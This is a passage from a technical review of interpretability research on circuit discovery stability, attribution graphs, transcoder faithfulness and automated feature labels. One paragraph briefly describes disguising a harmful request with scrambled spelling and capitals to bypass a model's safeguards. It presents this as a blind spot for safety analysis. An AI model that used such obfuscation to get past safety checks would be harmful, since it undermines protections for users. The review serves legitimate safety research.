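| Subject-verb agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |

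The overall average is 0.561, about what two 100-edge circuits would score if they shared 72 edges. This average includes a perfect score for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the circuit seems to have only one edge. Without that score, the average is about 0.50.

The Llama circuits for IOI did not match the model on two thirds of prompts, so their instability may only show that the search never found a working circuit. The greater-than results are more worrying, because those circuits matched the model about 80% of the time and still had low overlap.

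Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when Méloux and colleagues generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording. But the error of the Llama IOI circuits also fell from 0.66 to about 0.15, so the datasets probably differed in other ways.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also casts doubt on that reading. It describes a separate circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over many templates could therefore be stable and still mix two different circuits.

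The same paper introduces CEAP, which removes some of the instability. EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, while CEAP weights each step by how much the edge's value changes during that step. The circuits CEAP found on separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful.

Whole components look more stable than edges. In *CircuitKIT*, EAP-IG's circuits had an average overlap of 0.80–0.92 across three random seeds, in models from six families. However, these circuits appear to keep about 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54.

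### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied how they estimated the scores, combined them across prompts and replaced the removed values. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two of the resulting greater-than circuits had 10 and 28 edges. They shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, although their errors were almost the same (0.20 and 0.19).

The difference in size accounts for part of this. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. In the base Llama model, an IOI circuit with 448 edges and one with 7 had an index of 0.016. That figure is possible only if the larger circuit contained all seven edges of the smaller one, so the index can be close to zero even when one circuit contains the other.

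The index also gives every edge the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish circuits that differ only in trivial edges from circuits that differ in important ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a weighted index might reveal a stable core.

### When several circuits pass the same tests

A search can also be unstable because several different circuits pass the same tests. For example, when both inputs to an OR gate are on, a circuit that keeps only one of them gives the same output, whichever one it keeps. This problem is called non-identifiability.

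*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that many different circuits can explain the same behavior, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

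They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so language models, which use the same components for many tasks, may have fewer alternative circuits than expected for their size. The counts also treat two circuits as different even if they differ by only one connection.

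Very different circuits can also coexist in a real language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing edges and found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04, while two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

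Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. If each circuit produced the answer independently, removing one should have left the other nearly intact. Either the 96 edges they share are necessary or the leftover edges interfere.

The search also found a three-edge circuit for IOI, which seems too small to implement the algorithm from the hand analysis. A search that learns masks can apparently find a way to get the right answer that the model doesn't normally use.

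### Different edges, same computation?

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges work differently. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The rule stays the same whether the words are common or rare. They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

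Repeated searches within one band had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Overlap between bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Yet a circuit kept 99–102% of its accuracy when tested on prompts from another draw of the same band.

Edges that appeared under all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy. Adding edges that appeared under at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Even edges found for only one band were not specialised to it, since adding them to the shared edges helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on that band.

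To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results much like those for copying.

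This is good evidence that different edges don't imply different mechanisms, but it doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. Two circuits can be equally accurate for different reasons. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of prompts by chance. Makou and colleagues could also swap the model's internal state between bands with almost no loss. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed most of the answer.

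Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale planned to test 18,480 combinations of published settings for IOI in GPT-2 Small. One option crashed, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. The median overlap index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. But the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and about 79% of the pairs differed in size. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller.

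Mahale also turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved. The claims were most often about the early layers (41% of circuits), followed by the late layers (28%). Claims differed in 73% of pairs. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on the layers alone, compared with 38% for random circuits.

The main evidence against interchangeability is a low Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from the circuits' accuracy alone. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. But many of them hardly worked. A third had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. Circuits with near-chance accuracy won't agree beyond chance, whatever mechanism they came from. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which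 were right about 95% of the time. This result is harder to dismiss, although that depends on whether the circuits failed on the same few prompts.

Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mainly changed the method. In Mahale's results, 73.2% of pairs of claims disagreed. Using the same sample of prompts barely reduced this (to 73.1%), while using the same evaluation metric reduced it to 59%. Someone who repeats a search with the same settings will therefore probably reach a similar conclusion, but may reach a different one after making other reasonable choices.

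### Keeping only the edges that recur

Bagging, a standard remedy for unstable estimates, repeats a procedure on slightly different data and combines the results. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. Combining three searches raised their accuracy by about five percentage points. Repeating the search takes more computing time, and their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 each. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a stronger safeguard, a guarantee that a circuit's structure won't change if the dataset changes slightly.

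*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies a form of bagging to attribution graphs, but varies the pruning thresholds instead of the data. It prunes one graph in several ways and keeps only the edges that survive every time. The table gives the results for one prompt. "Influence retained" is the share of the full graph's influence on the output that flows through the remaining edges.

| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
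|---|---|---|
| Largest of three pruned graphs | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Middle graph | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Smallest graph | 625 | 0.78 |
| Edges in all three graphs | 625 | 0.78 |
| Edges in all 25 graphs from a finer grid | 180 | 0.72 |

The three-way vote removes 98% of the largest graph's edges and lowers the influence retained from 0.93 to 0.78. The 625 edges left are exactly those of the smallest graph, because each larger graph contains the smaller ones, so Parekh could have got the same result by using the strictest thresholds once.

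Some of the discarded edges carry signal. 6,214 of the edges that failed the vote accounted for 45% of the total influence, nearly as much as the 625 that passed, according to a separate measure that adds up the influence of individual edges. Parekh suggests showing the discarded edges to users as possible alternative pathways.

Parekh also corrupted the model's activations and restored some of them at positions on the surviving edges. On 17 of 20 prompts, this helped more than restoring comparable positions elsewhere. With a different kind of corruption, it did so on only 13, which could easily be chance. All the pruned graphs come from a single attribution run with the same features, so a strong edge that is wrong in that run can survive every vote.

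## Do attribution graphs describe the model or only its replacement?

An attribution graph traces a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the language model's MLP layers. A strong edge in the graph can therefore misrepresent the original model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method and measured how far the replacement departs from the original, mostly on an 18-layer research model.

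### How the graph is built

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)  and  ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, for k = 1 to l

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, and the encoder Eₗ determines how strongly each feature responds to it. JumpReLU sets a response to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The decoder Dₖₗ turns the active features of layer k into a contribution to the MLP output at layer l, and ŷₗ is the sum of these contributions.

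Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features:

L = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The true MLP output is yₗ, and Dᵢ is the concatenation of all of feature i's decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty.

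With a trained transcoder, researchers build a graph for one prompt in four steps.

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers that each layer divides by to keep its inputs at a standard scale). Both stay fixed from then on.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's version, then add back the difference between the two. These differences become error nodes.
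3. Calculate the edges between input tokens, active features, error nodes and output logits.
4. Prune the graph.

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the route from one feature to the next involves only additions and multiplications by constants. The edge from a source s to a target t is therefore a simple product:

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

The virtual weight w measures how much of what s writes reaches the direction that t reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.2 from a "Texas" feature (an activation of 2 times a weight of 0.6), 0.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.0, and the error node supplies 15% of it.

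To prune the graph, the algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding up paths of every length gives each node's total influence:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

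By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The algorithm measures influence using absolute values, so two large inputs that cancel out both count as influential. Ameisen and colleagues then group related nodes by hand because none of the automated groupings they tried was good enough.

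### Why an exact match proves little

Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model, which adds error nodes and fixed attention to the replacement model, gives exactly the same activations and output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. At every layer, the error node adds the difference between the original output y and the transcoder's output ŷ, so the sum ŷ + (y − ŷ) always equals y. Even a transcoder with random features would therefore match exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the match to error nodes that absorb whatever the transcoders miss.

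A graph is useful because it implies how changing one feature would affect others. For example, an edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" implies that weakening the first feature would weaken the second. In the original model, weakening "Texas" could also change where the attention heads attend, or the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to capture, but the local replacement model holds both constant. The transcoder might also compute the right MLP output in a different way than the MLP does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

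Lindsey and colleagues did this for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut that skipped the state. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model itself uses the intermediate step.

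### How closely the two models agree

The hardest test is to run the replacement model without error nodes. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still cites this figure.

The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy words. Agreement can be much higher on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the paper's memory tasks. But agreement is little evidence that the replacement works the same way as the original. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, and the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine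 details. It concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but two models can produce similar pictures in different ways.

Two further scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the input tokens to the output entirely through features. Ameisen and colleagues report the following figures alongside example graphs, using one prompt for the path lengths and another for the two scores.

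| Transcoder | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The per-layer version uses a separate transcoder for each layer. Its completeness is nearly the same, and its lower replacement score may come mostly from its longer paths. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, the cross-layer transcoder's average path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.8²·³, or about 60%, of its influence. With the per-layer version's 22% errors and 3.7 steps, about 40% is left. Both results are close to the scores in the table. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage therefore depends on whether the original model also has these shorter paths.

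Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs' predictions against the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly. They compared only the sizes of the effects, so the result doesn't show whether the graph predicts their direction correctly.

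Some of these comparisons are also easier to pass than others. To avoid counting a feature's effect twice, the experiment calculates the changed MLP outputs in advance and holds them fixed over a chosen range of layers. Suppose feature A excites B, which excites C. If B reads from within that range, the measured direct effect of A on B is guaranteed to match the graph's value, because the same multiplication produces both, so only the later effects on C and the output are informative.

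The broadest test perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The changes differed even more in size than in direction, and larger transcoders matched the size less accurately.

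Interventions on whole groups of features gave better results, but these tests were coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. Most of their measurements come from the 18-layer model, where the transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5%. The error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the best-known case studies.

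Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This is not an accuracy rate, because a satisfying graph can still be wrong and a correct one can be too complicated to follow. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. Even for rhyming poems, one of their most striking cases, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

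### What the graph leaves out

Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" led back to features on the "B" in the question. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer by directing attention. In another prompt, the model had to repeat the name "Sally" after the second "Aunt", and the graph showed only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally".

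Error nodes can hide a computation completely. In one test, a user disguised a request for a password-searching macro with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because such unusual text differs too much from the transcoder's training data. Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to bypass a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

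The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone, a researcher needs to know why those features are inactive, but the graph leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional Michael Batkin.

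### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing attention. Before a head decides where to attend, it gives each earlier position a score. This score depends on the product of two sets of features, so it splits into pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

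Feature i is active at the position the head attends from, feature j is active at a position it might attend to, vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, so researchers know which heads to examine.

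In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. In the "Sally" example, they attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' input, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

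The method also gave an unexpected result when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The model didn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow".

A head's attention to one position depends partly on its scores for the others, and the method still doesn't automatically show why those scores were lower. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because error nodes hid inputs from other words. They also switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which makes it easier to assign edges to heads. But the edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only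 for the prompt being studied.

### A transcoder that memorises

None of these additions guarantees that a transcoder computes the MLP output in the way the model does. In Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a network simple enough to understand completely shows how the two can differ. It calculates the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

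ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder then learned a feature that responded specifically to p and output p, although the original network treats p like any other input.

The sparsity penalty favours the memorised version because it needs only one active feature for p, while a faithful transcoder needs three, one for each 1. The two versions agree at p but respond differently to small changes. Suppose the memorised feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 at p. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the real network changes only its first output, but the memorised feature rises to 1.1 and raises all three outputs.

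To correct this difference, Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to each input. With the penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the three ordinary features were still slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary. Features that have large gradients but are barely active can sometimes lower the penalty without correcting the transcoder. In real models, several concepts share the same neurons and part of the Jacobian would reflect that sharing, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

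### A transcoder that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can also go wrong because its features can write to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them all into layer 1. The merged graph was easier to read but hid a process in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that process too, the simpler graph is wrong.

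*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the problem on a network with a known answer. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer uses only these intermediate results:

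i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | Answer i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-layer transcoder had 32 features per layer and was trained on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, then wrote both the intermediate results and the answer. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding intermediate results.

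A graph built from this transcoder would lead straight from the inputs to the answer, but in the real network the answer depends on the intermediate results. In the first row of the table, e and g are both 1. If a researcher sets e to 0 between the layers, the second layer calculates ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the replacement model, no feature reads e, so the answer stays at 1. The per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, reconstructed the outputs equally well and learned the real second step.

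The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because writing to an extra layer adds little to it. On the first row, one feature that writes both e and g has a decoder of length √2 (about 1.41). If it also writes the answer, the length rises to √3 (about 1.73). Ignoring the tanh, this adds 0.32 to the penalty, while a separate second-layer feature would add 1. Where the tanh has levelled off, the added penalty is close to zero. The shortcut is also sparser over all 16 inputs. A lookup table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs where at least one XOR is true has an average of 0.75 active features, compared with 1.25 for a faithful copy.

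One proposed remedy is to penalise a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer, so that writing the answer incurs a penalty of 1 whichever feature does it. This would remove the shortcut's reduced penalty without lowering the penalty on the faithful solution. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, a penalty of this kind made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

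### Does this happen in language models?

The toy network is small enough for a lookup table to be practical. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a full table would need about a million entries, so a language model's transcoder can't use one to skip every step. It could still take shortcuts for common phrases.

Which version the transcoder learned matters for predicting how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, even though a single layer can compute the same function. The network and a lookup table with a feature such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) for each entry are both correct on all 16 training inputs. But suppose a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1. The first layer gives e = 2, so the network's answer is 1, while the lookup table's answer is 0.

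The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in nearly the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all of a cross-layer transcoder's direct contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers, while the features of per-layer transcoders contributed fairly evenly at every depth.

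Both results fit the theory, but a transcoder that works as intended would also produce them. If several layers strengthen the same feature, a cross-layer transcoder should represent it once, at the earliest of those layers. Counting features by layer can't distinguish this merging from skipping a step. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two sources, so training differences may have contributed to its result.

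In one example, Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, which includes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for "sell" and related words. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and looked like pure memorisation. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

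This suggests that the cross-layer graph missed something real. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and features that can change a verb's form when a researcher steers them didn't necessarily produce "sell". The two graphs imply different results for an altered licence, which researchers could test.

### A return to the greater-than task

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used a task that people had already analysed by hand. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. Without error nodes, the replacement model's token accuracy was 59%. The team built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and picked out the features with the most influence on the most likely next tokens. They then varied the start year to see which end years each feature promoted.

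| Feature | Start years with an effect | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear pattern | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The broad outline matched the hand analysis. Information travelled from the start year to the end of the prompt, where features in the later layers raised the scores of later years. In the hand analysis, MLPs 9 and 10 had the clearest role, while the features Goodfire describes seem to come from layers 7 to 9, judging by their numbers. The two results may still be consistent, since these features can also write to the outputs of later MLPs.

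The details matched less well. In the hand analysis, individual neurons promoted years after the start year and suppressed earlier ones, whatever the start year was. Feature 425104, the strongest input to one of the likely answers, hardly depended on the start year and would promote "62" even after "90". Other features worked only for a narrow range of start years, more like entries in a table. Feature 402486 favoured low years, the opposite of what the task requires, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

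The most unexpected feature, 399423, promoted even years after odd ones and ranked 6th of 146 features for the answer "20". In ordinary text, it responded before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". The hand analysis contains nothing similar, but that is weak evidence that the feature is a false positive. The analysis measured only whether the model preferred later years to earlier ones, so it could easily have missed a preference for even numbers.

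Goodfire didn't ablate any of these features, so the study can't show which of them GPT-2 relies on. The team also took the features from one prompt and picked the clearest examples by hand. Averaging over many start years, as the hand analysis did, might remove some of the odd features. Some of them also behaved differently in ordinary text. For example, feature 349410 affected the task only when the start year was 11, but in ordinary text it responded before many kinds of small number.

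### Per-layer transcoders and raw neurons

Per-layer transcoders avoid the shortcut across layers, but they can still memorise, as in Olah's example. In the perturbation tests on the 18-layer model, they predicted the direction of changes about as well as cross-layer transcoders. Their errors in predicting the size of changes were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster afterwards. Their graphs also have longer chains, so there are more places where a missing feature can break a trace.

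Tracing the model's own neurons instead needs no trained replacement and leaves no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoders, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* objects that this comparison included only neurons above an activation threshold. When it used the attribution method RelP to choose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement.

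The same paper repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The search returned 257 neurons, from which people picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Finding the same steps in a different model, with different units, makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the transcoder. Selecting neurons by hand weakens this evidence, because the people choosing them already knew which groups to look for.

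Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of the features closely copy a single neuron. In late layers, these copies often accounted for about half of all feature activity. The other features were much less reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about a million features twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features reappeared, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

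They also compared Jacobians, the measure Olah proposed. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's similarity to the real MLP was about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. This suggests that most of the other features don't follow the MLP's local calculation, although Olah's argument about shared neurons means a perfect score isn't the right target.

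Shabalin and Piotrowski also matched the original model's predictions more closely with a few dozen of the most active neurons per layer, plus a trained linear correction, than with a transcoder. This comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. The transcoders did reconstruct those outputs better.

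The results for cross-layer transcoders are preliminary and come from only two small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper interprets this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers wouldn't resemble any one neuron either.

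Neurons also have drawbacks, including mixed meanings that are most noticeable when the neurons are only moderately active. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. For the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner "red" features. The neuron graphs also keep attention patterns fixed when assigning credit, so they can't explain the multiple-choice answer either.

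## How accurate are automatically written feature labels?

Most people rely on feature labels, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", to understand an attribution graph, and a language model usually writes these labels. The labels tend to fit the texts that activate a feature most strongly. They are a less reliable guide to which other texts will activate it, and most don't describe how the feature affects the model's output.

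### Writing a label

The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description. It then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is the simulation score. Over 1,000 labels, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

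Later work mostly labels autoencoder features instead. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline that runs a model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, the pipeline then prompts Llama 3.1 70B to write a label based on 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens highlighted. They estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

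Labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly are concise but often too narrow, while labels based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths can be too vague to mean much.

### What the scores miss

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a classifier between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. They introduced several scores, including the three below, that need less computation than simulation.

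| Score | Task for the scoring model | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Labels that are too broad |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | Right topic, wrong word |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the highlighted tokens are the activating ones | Right word, wrong context |
| Intervention | Judge how well the label fits text that the model writes while someone alters the feature | Wrong account of what activates the feature |

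Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* why simulation scoring misses labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵), so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

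Detection has the same weakness when its inactive passages are chosen at random. Even with 50 passages, the chance that any of them contains "2001" is only about 5%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by adding passages that activate a similar feature but not the labelled one.

Some feature labels in public catalogues are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

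A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Inactive passages averaged 3.6 highlighted tokens, compared with 1.9 for active ones. A rule that only counted highlights, and was given the number in the inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time, while the language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. When Chen removed this clue, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy hardly changed, so it probably hadn't been using it, though a scorer trained on such data might learn to use it.

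Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For detection, the most stable of their four scores, the share was 82–93% when they only reworded the labels, but 7–18% when they drew a new random sample of activating passages. The average score over all features barely changed. Detection scores can therefore be a reasonable summary of a whole dictionary but a poor reason to trust a particular label.

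### Early tests of neuron labels

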